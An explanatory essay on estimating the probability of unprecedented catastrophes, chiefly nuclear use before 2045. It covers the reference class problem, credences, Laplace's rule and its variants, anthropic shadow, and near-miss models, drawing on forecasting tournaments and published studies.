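# Forecasting Events Without a Reference Class: Nuclear Use and Other Unprecedented Catastrophes

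## What is being forecast and what the probability means

Forecasting without a reference class means estimating the probability of an event that has never happened, or that happened only in circumstances that will not return. The use of a nuclear weapon in war is the main example, and human extinction is the extreme one. People have to make such forecasts, or judge other people's, whenever they decide how much effort to put into preventing an unprecedented disaster.

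A typical question is whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon in war before 2045, the hundredth year after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. For most political questions, a good forecaster starts by counting past cases. To judge whether a prime minister will still hold office a year from now, the forecaster works out how many of that country's earlier prime ministers lasted another year. Those earlier prime ministers are the reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to guide the forecast. The share who lasted is the base rate, which is how often the event happened in the reference class. The forecaster then adjusts the estimate up or down for whatever is special about the present case.

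Counting past cases barely helps in forecasting the use of nuclear weapons, because there are so few. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan within three days in August 1945, and nobody has used one in war since. *Nuclear History* (2026), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in August 2026, describes those bombings as the last such use. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), from the end of November, gives no sign of any later use. It covers the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres called eliminating nuclear weapons the only guarantee that "they will never be used again".

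So the record consists of one war and 81 years without nuclear use, and even the war is a poor guide. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) points out that Japan did not know nuclear weapons existed, so the United States could not have forced a surrender merely by threatening to use them. Neither Japan nor any other country could have retaliated with nuclear weapons at the time. Only a handful of crises since then have made nuclear use even remotely plausible.

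### One event, many classes

A shortage of cases is only part of the trouble. Any event belongs to many classes at once, and the frequency differs from class to class. A fifty-year-old woman who wants to know her chance of reaching eighty is also a smoker, a city-dweller and the daughter of parents who died young, and the statistics give a different answer for each group. For nuclear use, one could count the years since 1945, or the wars in which at least one side had nuclear weapons, or the crises between two nuclear-armed states. The choice matters a good deal. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 contest in which 169 experts and forecasters predicted threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other, one team found that different base rates led to estimates at least ten times apart, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell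 us about nuclear risk?*

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They usually treat it as an objection to frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency in some class. If an event has different frequencies in different classes, frequentists cannot say which one is its probability. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that each of the rival theories has versions with a reference class problem of their own. These theories define probability as the share of equally possible cases, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, the physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, or a person's degree of belief. In Hájek's view, the versions that avoid the problem leave it unclear why anyone should let probabilities guide their actions.

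Hájek then splits the problem into a metaphysical half and an epistemological half. The metaphysical half is the question of which number is the event's real probability. Hájek thinks this question is mistaken, because an event has a probability only relative to some description of the situation. The chance of nuclear use in a year, given only that the year falls after 1945, differs from the chance given that two nuclear-armed states are fighting a large conventional war, but the two numbers don't contradict each other. The forecaster's actual difficulty is epistemological. Someone who knows a hundred facts about the present situation still has to decide which of them to base the estimate on, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

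The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest reference class for which reliable statistics exist. This works tolerably well for life insurance, but with nuclear weapons, narrowing the class almost immediately leaves no cases in it. The most relevant cases would be full-scale wars between nuclear-armed states, and there have been none.

Every event resembles something, but the closeness of the resemblance and the number of cases vary, so events do not divide neatly into those with a reference class and those without one. The Carnegie Endowment notes that states have put their nuclear forces on alert several times, so that step towards war has some history. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war. No use of them has killed ten million people, although other wars have killed that many, and human extinction has no human precedent at all.

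*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes a large number of predictions at once, as a hospital or bank might with a machine-learning model, but cannot solve it for an individual case. Whether nuclear weapons will be used before 2045 is an individual case.

### What the probability of a single event can mean

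A probability of 5% that is not based on a frequency is usually interpreted as a degree of belief, or credence, which is reflected in the bets a person would accept. Someone with a credence of 5% in nuclear use before 2045 should consider five cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens, ignoring interest and any change in the dollar's value afterwards.

A person's credences also have to be consistent with one another. Suppose someone gives 3% to any nuclear use before 2045 and 4% to nuclear use in that period that kills more than 1,000 people. They should then be willing to sell for three cents a ticket that pays a dollar if any nuclear weapon is used, and to buy for four cents a ticket that pays a dollar if nuclear use kills more than 1,000 people. If no weapon is used, neither ticket pays, and if more than 1,000 people die, the two payouts cancel, so in both cases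 they lose a cent. If a weapon is used but 1,000 people or fewer die, they also owe a dollar. They lose in every case because they rated one kind of nuclear use as more likely than nuclear use of any kind. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they call credences coherent if no Dutch book can be made against the person who holds them.

Coherence is a weak test, though, because a person can put the probability of nuclear use at 0.1% or at 60% and be coherent either way. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller had proposed treating the probabilities that doctors use as credences about individual patients. Devanesan replies that calling them credences doesn't solve the real problem, which is deciding which objective considerations should count in the individual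 case. This is the epistemological half of the reference class problem, as Hájek divides it.

Some economists went further and denied that such uncertainty has a measure at all. Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) uses "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. Knight was mainly concerned with business decisions, many of which are too unusual to group with others and tabulate. John Maynard Keynes, writing in 1937, arranged examples along a scale. Roulette is not uncertain in Keynes's sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. Keynes placed the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead at the far end, and wrote that "we simply do not know" about such matters.

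Rob Wiblin, of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that a popular version of this view, which puts the chance of any unprecedented event at 50/50 because nobody knows it, leads to a contradiction. Someone who holds it must give a 50% chance to a total nuclear war in the next hundred years, 50% to one in the hundred years after that, and 50% to one at some point in the whole two hundred.

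Strictly, it is not quite one. Write A for a war in the first century and B for a war in the second. The rule for combining them is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

If the first three terms all equal 50%, then P(A and B) must equal 50% too. That is possible only if a war in either century guarantees a war in the other, which hardly anyone believes. If the two centuries were independent, the chance of war over the whole period would be 75%. Answers of 50% would contradict each other outright if three separate questions were about the chance that the *first* total nuclear war falls in the 2030s, in the 2040s and in the 2050s. At most one of these can happen, so the probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%, but three answers of 50% add up to 150%.

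Wiblin's argument refutes the 50/50 rule but does not answer Knight and Keynes, who would decline to give a number at all. The practical reply to them, which Keynes partly made himself, is that people still have to act, and in acting they weigh chances whether or not they write them down. The Carnegie Endowment quotes a history of the Cuban Missile Crisis by James Blight and David Welch, in which American hawks preferred whatever seemed most likely to get the Soviet missiles out of Cuba, even at a small risk of disaster, while doves preferred whatever made a nuclear catastrophe least likely. Both groups were comparing probabilities, though neither had a frequency to consult.

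A forecaster who refuses to give a number can still know something about the probability. Almost everyone would agree that extinction before 2045 is less likely than some nuclear use before 2045, and few would put nuclear use at 90%. Such comparisons and bounds are a rough kind of measurement, and a forecaster can honestly report a range.

The range may be very wide, however, and evidence supports Knight and Keynes on this point. The Carnegie Endowment recounts that in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their highest estimate was four million times their lowest. The objection does not rule out numerical estimates, but it is a good reason not to treat any single one as precise.

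### What irreversibility adds

Weather forecasters become skilled because they can check their forecasts against the weather every day. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, had similar feedback, mostly on questions that were settled within about a year. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a survey of forecasts of nuclear risk, point out that much of the evidence for such skill comes from forecasts one to six months ahead. Experts, meaning people with professional knowledge of the subject regardless of their forecasting record, know far more about arsenals and doctrine, but they have had no more chance than anyone else to learn from the results of their forecasts about nuclear war.

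Waiting to see what happens does little to show which of two low forecasts is better, unless the catastrophe occurs. Suppose Anna gives 1% to a nuclear catastrophe before 2045 and Ben gives 5%. If none occurs, Anna had put 99% on the outcome and Ben 95%, so the result favours Anna by a factor of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. If the catastrophe does occur, the result favours Ben by a factor of five. That is stronger evidence, but it comes too late to be useful. Many repeated trials would show whose forecasts were more accurate, and an engineer can run such trials for an ordinary rare event, such as the failure of a machine part. Nuclear war can't be repeated in this way, because the first one would change what every government believes and does, and a second would no longer be a trial of the same thing.

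This removes a way of learning that societies rely on elsewhere. Aviation authorities tighten their rules after a crash and learn from later flights whether the new rules work. With a large enough catastrophe, people have to choose their precautions before they get any such feedback.

Forecasts of human extinction are the hardest to score, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened. A forecaster who answers 0% can never get a bad score, since scoring can only happen if humanity survives. Betting doesn't work either, because a ticket that pays out on extinction is worthless to its holder. A forecaster can still give the credence a meaning by comparing it with a known chance, such as by asking whether extinction before 2100 is more or less likely than drawing the one red ball from an urn of a thousand. People can answer that sincerely, but no reward or penalty tied to the outcome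 can make them answer carefully.

### Stating the event

Much apparent disagreement about nuclear risk comes from people estimating the probability of different events. "Nuclear war" might mean one warhead detonated over an empty sea or the end of civilisation. The outcomes researchers have asked about can be roughly ranked by severity.

| Outcome | What has to happen | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
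| Any detonation abroad | A state explodes a nuclear weapon outside its own territory; no deaths required | As long as the crisis lasts | Carnegie Endowment |
| 1,000 deaths | Use of a nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people in a single event | By the end of 2024 or 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 10 million deaths | Incidents involving nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years | By 2045 | Williams and colleagues |
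| A tenth of humanity | Such incidents kill more than 10% of people alive, within five years | By the end of 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Extinction | Such incidents end humanity or leave fewer than 5,000 people | By the end of 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |

The atomic bombings of 1945 had killed 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki by the end of that year, according to *Nagasaki marks 81st atomic bomb anniversary* (Yamaguchi, 2026). Each death toll is far above the 1,000-death threshold, but together they come to only about a fiftieth of ten million. The historical record is therefore thin for the lower thresholds and nonexistent for the higher ones. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for a "nuclear catastrophe" at ten million deaths, partly because the capacity to destroy on that scale within minutes distinguishes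 nuclear weapons from others. They also thought that experts had discussed how to prevent any nuclear use more than how to prevent the worst cases, and that the best measures against each might differ.

The lowest rung is the hardest to define. Strategists distinguish a test, which checks that a weapon works, from a demonstration, which signals willingness to use one without doing an adversary much physical harm, and both from an attack. The Carnegie Endowment describes a case that doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. A state explodes a small weapon high above international waters and calls it a test, but it has set up no test equipment. The electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on an adversary's warships nearby but kills nobody. The study avoided classifying such cases by counting every detonation outside the state's own territory. It acknowledges that this puts a Russian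 test above the Kara Sea in the same category as a nuclear strike on Kyiv.

That rule is clear, but outside the crisis scenarios for which Carnegie designed it, it would count some ordinary Cold War tests, such as Britain's first, off the coast of Australia in 1952. It would also exclude a state's use of nuclear weapons on its own soil to stop an invading army, a possible flaw acknowledged in the study. Defining nuclear use as the detonation of a nuclear weapon against an adversary is closer to what most people mean by the term. This definition includes the defensive case and excludes pure tests, but people could still disagree about whether demonstrations count.

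A forecasting question also needs to specify whether accidents and terrorism count. Williams and colleagues asked separately about accidental, inadvertent and deliberate detonations. The XPT's organisers excluded accidental detonations and weapons tests but counted a deliberate launch in response to a false alarm. They had in mind a 1983 incident in which Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false. If his superiors had believed the warning and fired, the launch would have been mistaken but deliberate. The organisers also avoided the phrase "nuclear war" so that a terrorist bomb would count. The question that opened this section includes the words "in war", so careful readers could disagree about whether a terrorist attack would count.

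Williams and colleagues give the deadline as both "before 2045" and "by 2045". The first ends on the last day of 2044, while the second can be read as including all of 2045. Over about twenty years, the extra year adds roughly a twentieth to the time at risk, which is small beside the other uncertainties. A limit on when the deaths occur can matter more. If a war in 2043 led to a famine that passed ten million deaths only in 2046, the wording leaves room for dispute about whether it counts. The Carnegie study set no fixed period for the deaths. Its nuclear specialists expected a conflict to unfold fast, and some of them said that a one-year limit would hardly change their answers. Most of the forecasters expected slower events and would have lowered their answers under such a limit.

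Once the definitions and deadlines match, coherent forecasts can never give a higher rung a greater probability than a lower rung that contains it. But a lower rung does not always contain the higher ones. For example, a detonation on a state's own soil that killed thousands of invaders would meet the 1,000-death threshold but fall outside Carnegie's lowest rung.

Forecasters must separately judge how much less likely each more severe outcome is, and the differences can be large. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear use would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2030, a 0.5% chance that it would kill a tenth of humanity and a 0.001% chance that it would cause extinction. Only 37 superforecasters answered the question about 1,000 deaths, against 88 for the other two. A newspaper could report any of these figures as the chance of nuclear disaster by 2030,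 though the largest is 4,000 times the smallest.

No fixed ratio links the probability of one outcome to the probability of a worse one. To estimate the chance that a first detonation leads to the death of a tenth of humanity, a forecaster has to judge whether the fighting would spread, whether commanders would aim at cities, and how severe a nuclear winter (the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause) would follow. Two people can agree on the chance that someone fires a nuclear weapon and still differ a hundredfold on the chance of extinction. Differences between the events also complicate comparisons over time. Williams and colleagues list a 2005 survey of security experts about a "nuclear attack" within five or ten years, and a 2015 survey about a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War within 25. We can't tell from those two results whether the experts grew more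 worried over the decade.

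## Estimating a rate from a record without the event

The simplest estimate of how often something happens is the number of times it has happened divided by the number of years on record. For nuclear use since the bombing of Nagasaki, that is 0 divided by 81, or 0% a year. This can't be right, because it implies that nuclear use is impossible, and the estimate would have been the same after a single week without nuclear use. Statisticians have several ways to estimate a rate above zero from such a record. Most of them combine the record with a prior, an assumption about which rates were plausible before the record began. With only 81 years of data, the choice of prior has a large effect on the estimate.

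### From zero events to an annual rate

The best-known method is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It treats each year as a trial in which the event happens with the same unknown probability p. The prior is uniform, meaning that every value of p from 0 to 1 counts as equally plausible before any data come in. For a given p, the chance of n years in a row without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Bayes' rule weights each value of p by how probable that value made the record, and the chance of the event next year is the weighted average of p:

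∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)] ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2).

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. If the event happened in s of the n years, the same calculation gives (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is equivalent to adding two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without. For 81 years without nuclear use, the estimate is 1/83, or about 1.2% a year.

That figure is an average over a wide range of rates that are still possible. Under the same prior, there is a 5% chance that the true rate is below 0.06% a year and a 5% chance that it is above 3.6%.

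The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that puts more weight on values of p close to 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). Jeffreys chose this form so that the answer would not depend on whether one describes the unknown as a probability, as odds or in some other way. The prior has the same effect as adding half an event and half a non-event to the record, so the estimate becomes (s + ½)/(n + 1). For nuclear use this is 0.5/82, or about 0.6% a year, about half of Laplace's figure from the same record.

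The rule of three needs no prior, but it gives an upper bound on the rate rather than a best guess. Setting (1 − p)⁸¹ equal to 5% gives p = 3.6%. At any higher annual rate, a run of 81 quiet years would occur less than one time in twenty. The shortcut 3/n gives nearly the same bound, 3.7%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Quoting this bound as a best guess would roughly triple Laplace's estimate. The bound also doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower, since assigning a probability to the true rate requires a prior.

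Laplace's rule also gives a chance of nuclear use by 2045, 19 years ahead. The chance of no use in the first year is 82/83. If that year passes without use, the record is a year longer, so the chance for the second year is 83/84, and so on up to 100/101. Multiplied together, these fractions cancel to 82/101, so the chance of no use by 2045 is 81% and the chance of use is 19%. A Jeffreys prior on the rate at which events arrive, instead of on a yearly probability, gives a √(81/100), or 90%, chance of no use and a 10% chance of use.

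The record isn't enough to determine which of these is right. It fits the Jeffreys prior better, since 81 years without nuclear use had about a 6% chance under that prior and only 1.2% under the uniform one. But the same test would favour even more optimistic priors, and most of all one on which nuclear use is impossible, because that prior makes a record without it certain. Waiting wouldn't help much either, since having no nuclear use through 2045 would favour the 10% forecast over the 19% forecast by a factor of only 1.1.

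### Years, months or days

Laplace's rule requires a number of trials, but history is continuous, so the forecaster has to choose how to divide it. Before any data, yearly trials give a 50% chance of the event in the first year. With monthly trials, the chance of a first year without the event is ½ × ⅔ × … × 12/13 = 1/13, so the chance of the event is 92%. With daily trials, it is over 99%. These estimates use the same evidence and differ only because a uniform prior on the monthly probability is a different belief from a uniform prior on the yearly one.

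Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, illustrate the trouble with an invented region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. One seismologist treats the decade as a single trial and finds a two-thirds chance that the next decade will be quiet too. A colleague treats it as ten trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches one half, and Sevilla and Erdil propose using this limit. If T is the length of the record and t the length of the forecast, then

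P(no event in the next t years) = (1 + t/T)⁻¹ = T/(T + t).

Only the ratio of t to T matters, so the choice of time unit doesn't affect the result. For nuclear use, the formula gives a probability of 1/82 for the coming year and 19% by 2045, with even odds of another 81 years without use. Replacing yearly trials with this formula barely changes the result after such a long record, raising the probability by 2045 from 18.8% to 19.0%. The change matters much more for a hazard that is only a few years old.

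Sevilla and Erdil also try a more principled method, which assumes that events arrive at random at a constant rate λ. They look for a prior on λ that doesn't depend on the unit of time, and the only one is proportional to 1/λ. After s events in a record of length T, this prior gives a chance of (1 + t/T)⁻ˢ that no further event occurs over a further time t. The formula works well if s is at least one, but if s is zero it makes the chance of no event 100%, so they add one imaginary event by hand. The result doesn't depend on the unit of time, but it still needs Laplace's imaginary event. They warn that it will mislead when people had good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short.

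### What people knew before the record began

Sevilla and Erdil refer readers with such background knowledge to Tom Davidson, who argues that Laplace's rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events. The overestimate is easiest to see at the start of a record. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb, and a war between two nuclear-armed states became possible. Laplace's rule would have put the chance of one in the following year at 50%. An informed person would have given a much lower figure, knowing how seldom the strongest states of any period start an all-out war with each other. The rule ignores that knowledge, and the resulting error shrinks as years pass without such a war but never disappears.

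The same weakness leads to contradictions. Since August 1945 there has been no nuclear use, no nuclear catastrophe with ten million deaths and no human extinction. Laplace's rule gives each of them a probability of 1/83 a year, even though extinction is obviously less likely than a single detonation. Applying the rule separately to each of the nine nuclear-armed states also gives each one a 1/83 chance a year of being the next to use a nuclear weapon. These chances add up to about 11% a year, whereas applying the rule to nuclear use by anyone gives 1.2%.

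Davidson's remedy is to choose the first year's probability from outside knowledge. If that probability is 1/M, it falls to 1/(M + n) after n years without the event. Laplace's rule is the special case where M is 2. Starting in 1945 with a first-year probability of one in fifty gives an annual probability of 1/131 now, or about 0.8%, and a 13% chance of the event by 2045. Starting with one in a thousand gives a 1.7% chance by 2045. This also solves the time-unit problem, because a forecaster who works in months will choose a correspondingly smaller probability for the first month.

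The forecaster still has to choose M, which brings back the reference class problem. M could be based on the frequency of all-out wars between the two most powerful states, but nuclear weapons may have made such wars much rarer, and one could be fought without nuclear weapons. The record matters more than the choice of M when M is small compared with 81, but when M is in the hundreds, the forecast mostly reflects the forecaster's prior opinion. Sevilla and Erdil think Davidson's approach is sound when suitable reference classes exist, but prefer their own formula for a quick estimate because it avoids such choices.

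Every version also needs a starting date. Starting in 1949 instead of 1945 hardly matters, since Laplace's rule then gives 1/79. Someone who thinks the end of the Cold War fundamentally changed the risk might start in December 1991, which leaves 35 years without nuclear use, a rate of 2.7% a year and a 35% chance of nuclear use by 2045. Strangely, leaving out the Cold War, which most people consider the more dangerous period, nearly doubles that chance. This happens because a longer record without nuclear use lowers the estimate, however dangerous those years were.

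Starting the record before 1945 would be a worse mistake, since nobody could have used a nuclear weapon then. Humanity's much longer survival does help set an upper limit on the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, which people have always faced. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used it this way in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019) and left nuclear weapons out of their estimates.

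### Zero, one or two events

Forecasters in the XPT had to make these choices in 2022, when they had 77 years of history to draw on. The tournament defined a nuclear catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most common base rate was zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell far short of that threshold. Some forecasters instead counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gave one event or two, depending on whether they treated the two bombings as one. Others excluded the Second World War as exceptional, which again gave zero. Those who settled on zero had no agreed way to proceed. Some applied the rule of three or another statistical method, and others described no method.

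The choice of which past events to count explains only part of the tenfold differences that one XPT team reported. With 77 years of data, Laplace's formula gives 1.3% a year for zero events, 2.5% for one and 3.8% for two, a threefold range. The rest has to come from the prior, or from the step between any nuclear use and a catastrophe. Forecasters who start from hostile uses must multiply by the chance that a use would lead to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Applying Laplace's rule directly to the absence of catastrophes skips that step and gives about 9% for a catastrophe by the end of 2030. The median superforecaster said 0.5%, so most superforecasters cannot have used the rule's result without adjusting it.

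In Sevilla and Erdil's formula, the forecast for 2045 depends on the count of events, s. If the observation period is fixed in advance, they raise T/(T + t) to the power s + 1. If the period begins with the first event because that event started the count, they leave it out of s, since a record chosen in this way was bound to contain it. Hiroshima could be treated either way. It started the period of non-use, but it also came within weeks of the first nuclear test, so any record that starts with the weapon itself would include it near the beginning.

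| Assumption | Chance in the next year | Chance by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No events since 1945, one-in-a-thousand chance in the first year | 0.09% | 1.7% |
| No events since 1945, Jeffreys prior | 0.6% | 10% |
| No events since 1945, one-in-fifty chance in the first year | 0.8% | 13% |
| No events since 1945, Laplace's rule | 1.2% | 19% |
| One event in a fixed period of 81 years | 2.4% | 34% |
| No events since 1991, Laplace's rule | 2.7% | 35% |
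| Two events in a fixed period of 81 years | 3.6% | 47% |

### From one year to a century

Published forecasts cover anything from a month to a century, so comparing them means converting between annual and cumulative probabilities. If the annual rate is p and stays the same, the chance of at least one event in t years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ, and in reverse, p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/t).

For example, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear use would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2030. That forecast covered about eight years, so the annual chance is roughly 0.5%.

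These formulas are correct for a known rate but mislead when the rate is uncertain. Compounding Laplace's annual estimate of 1/83 over a hundred years gives a 70% chance of nuclear use. Applying Laplace's rule directly to the same hundred years gives 1 − 82/182, or 55%.

A simple case shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the world is equally likely to be safe, with a 0.2% annual rate of nuclear use, or dangerous, with a 2.2% rate. The average rate is 1.2%, which compounds to a 70% chance over a century. But the safe world has an 18% chance of nuclear use over the century and the dangerous world 89%, which average only 54%. Only the first use counts, and in the dangerous world it is increasingly likely to have already happened, so that world's high rate adds less to the total each year. Years without nuclear use are also evidence that the world is the safe one. After fifty of them,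 the chance of being in the dangerous world would have fallen from 50% to 27%, and the expected annual rate from 1.2% to 0.7%. Compounding the original average assumes that the expected rate stays at 1.2% however many years pass without nuclear use.

The same point applies to short forecasts made during a crisis. In late 2022, a group of forecasters put the chance of a hostile nuclear detonation in Europe over the next six months at 4%. *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon*, which reports the forecast, adds that nuclear use would become overwhelmingly likely if such a danger persisted for decades. At a true rate of 4% every six months, the chance would pass 90% within thirty years. But if the war in Ukraine lasted ten years without a detonation, that would be a good reason to think the 4% had been too high from the start.

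### When the risk itself changes

All these methods treat the years as interchangeable, but the danger rises and falls. Three weeks before their 4% estimate, the same forecasters had given more than double that. They lowered it as Russia showed that it was committed to fighting with conventional weapons. The Carnegie Endowment cites Antony Blinken, the former US secretary of state, as saying that the chance of Russian nuclear use went "from 5 to 15 per cent". In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median participant thought that a conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe.

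An average annual rate can still give the right total risk over a long period in which the risk varies. Suppose that 17 of the 19 years to 2045 are calm, with a 0.5% chance of nuclear use in each, and that two are crisis years with a 5% chance in each. The chance of nuclear use over the whole period is about 17%, almost the same as with a steady 1% a year. But more than half of that risk falls in the two crisis years, and the 1% average is double the risk in a calm year and a fifth of the risk in a crisis year. A forecaster looking only a year or two ahead needs to know which kind of year it is and can't learn that from the long record.

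XPT teams disagreed in 2022 about whether the risk was constant over time. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes a team that described two camps. One spread the probability evenly, while the other saw the period up to the end of 2024 as unusually dangerous because of the war in Ukraine and tension between China and the United States. The first camp suspected the second of recency bias, giving too much weight to the latest news. The median superforecaster leaned slightly towards seeing the near term as more dangerous. The median forecasts for nuclear use that kills more than 1,000 people imply about 0.7% a year up to the end of 2024 and 0.4% a year for the rest of the decade.

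### The anthropic shadow

A record might mislead even if it is long and the risk was steady, because only survivors can examine it. If a nuclear war had killed everyone in 1962, nobody would be alive to count the years since 1945. Some researchers conclude that a peaceful record is weak evidence of safety, since any observers would see such a record no matter how dangerous the world had been.

Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, gave a simple model of this. Suppose a vast volcanic eruption has probability P in some past period, and humanity would survive it with probability Q. Among the histories that still contain people, the share with an eruption is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the share is one in eleven, so survivors who took their own past as typical would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, the factor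 grows without limit. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, named the effect and argued that it leads people to underestimate natural risks such as asteroid impacts. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already made a similar argument about the whole planet. They argued that even after almost four billion years of life on Earth, we cannot rule out that cosmic disasters typically sterilise a neighbourhood like ours every 10,000 years. Turchin, who defends the idea, includes nuclear war among the risks that people may underestimate for this reason.

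Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this is only half of the calculation. It is true that survivors should expect to find fewer eruptions in their past than the real rate would suggest. But their survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel. For n periods with k eruptions, none of them fatal, the probability of the record is proportional to

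pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ.

The last factor is the same for every value of p, so it does not affect which values the record supports. If there were no eruptions, the expression reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the starting point for Laplace's rule. The shadow appears only if one conditions on survival by dividing by its probability, (1 − p + pQ)ⁿ. When every eruption is fatal, the result is 1 for every p, so the record gives no information about p.

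The dispute is therefore about whether people may count their own survival as evidence. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and whose existence never depended on eruptions here. She can plainly learn from the Earth's quiet history, and an Earthling who knows the same facts has no reason to reach a different conclusion. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay from 2022, makes the same point with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Players who always keep the same gun for a second round survive both rounds about half the time, while players who always switch survive both about one time in a thousand. Keeping or switching would make no difference if surviving the first round carried no information about the gun.

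The critics' case rests on contested assumptions. Thomas assumes that one's beliefs should match known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever live, and acknowledges that philosophers disagree about this. *Against Anthropic Shadow* concedes that the effect returns if there are very many inhabited planets and people regard themselves as a random draw from observers at exactly the same stage of their planet's history. But it finds no good reason to prefer this narrow group, and with a broader one, such as everyone who ever lives on those planets, the argument no longer works as its supporters stated it.

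Whether the shadow is real makes little difference to most nuclear forecasts. It matters only to the extent that the event would have removed the observers, as a contributor to the online discussion *Nuclear war anthropics* accepts. If Q is the share of people who survive, Ćirković's correction is at most a factor of 1/Q. For a war that killed a tenth of humanity, that limit is 1.11, far smaller than the gap between Laplace and Jeffreys, and for a single detonation there is practically no correction. The correction could be large for extinction, but even with no shadow, 81 years without extinction would be strong evidence only against rates of several per cent a year.

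## Using crises and near misses as evidence

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but governments have come through dozens of crises and false alarms in that time. A forecaster can use this fuller record by estimating how often such incidents happen and how likely one is to end in nuclear use:

annual rate of nuclear use = incidents per year × probability that an incident ends in nuclear use.

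Engineers do the same for machines that have not yet failed. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman gives the example of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crash until July 2000. Then a tyre burst on the runway and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Concorde's tyres had been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a tank. Anyone who combined those figures with a reasonable guess at the chance of a fire could have seen the danger before the first crash.

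The second number in the formula is harder to estimate for nuclear weapons. The following example uses three sets of inputs for crises as serious as the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

| Inputs | Crises | Chance that a crisis ends in nuclear use | Annual rate | Chance by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One in 100 years | 2% | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| Middle | One in 50 years | 10% | 0.2% | 4% |
| High | Six in 100 years | One in three | 2% | 32% |

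The high rate is 100 times the low one. The frequency of crises accounts for a factor of six, and the chance that a crisis ends in nuclear use accounts for a factor of about 17.

### What counts as an incident

In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) tried to cover every route to a nuclear war between states with 14 scenarios. In six, a state knowingly strikes first while fighting a war directly, supporting one side in someone else's war, or facing a crisis without any fighting. Each of these situations can escalate deliberately or inadvertently. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes another state has attacked it with nuclear weapons, and "retaliates". Four of those begin with a real explosion, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb, and four with a false alarm, such as a computer fault or a military exercise that looks like an attack.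 The total rate of nuclear war is the sum of the rates of all 14 scenarios.

To supply data for the model, Baum and colleagues collected 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. The list includes the Second World War, the only entry in which nuclear weapons were used. It also includes an incident during the Cuban crisis, when a bear set off an intruder alarm in Minnesota, the wrong siren sounded at an airbase in Wisconsin, and nuclear-armed aircraft headed for the runway. Another entry is Islamic State's attempt in 2014 to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist. Baum and colleagues found no incidents for two of the 14 scenarios.

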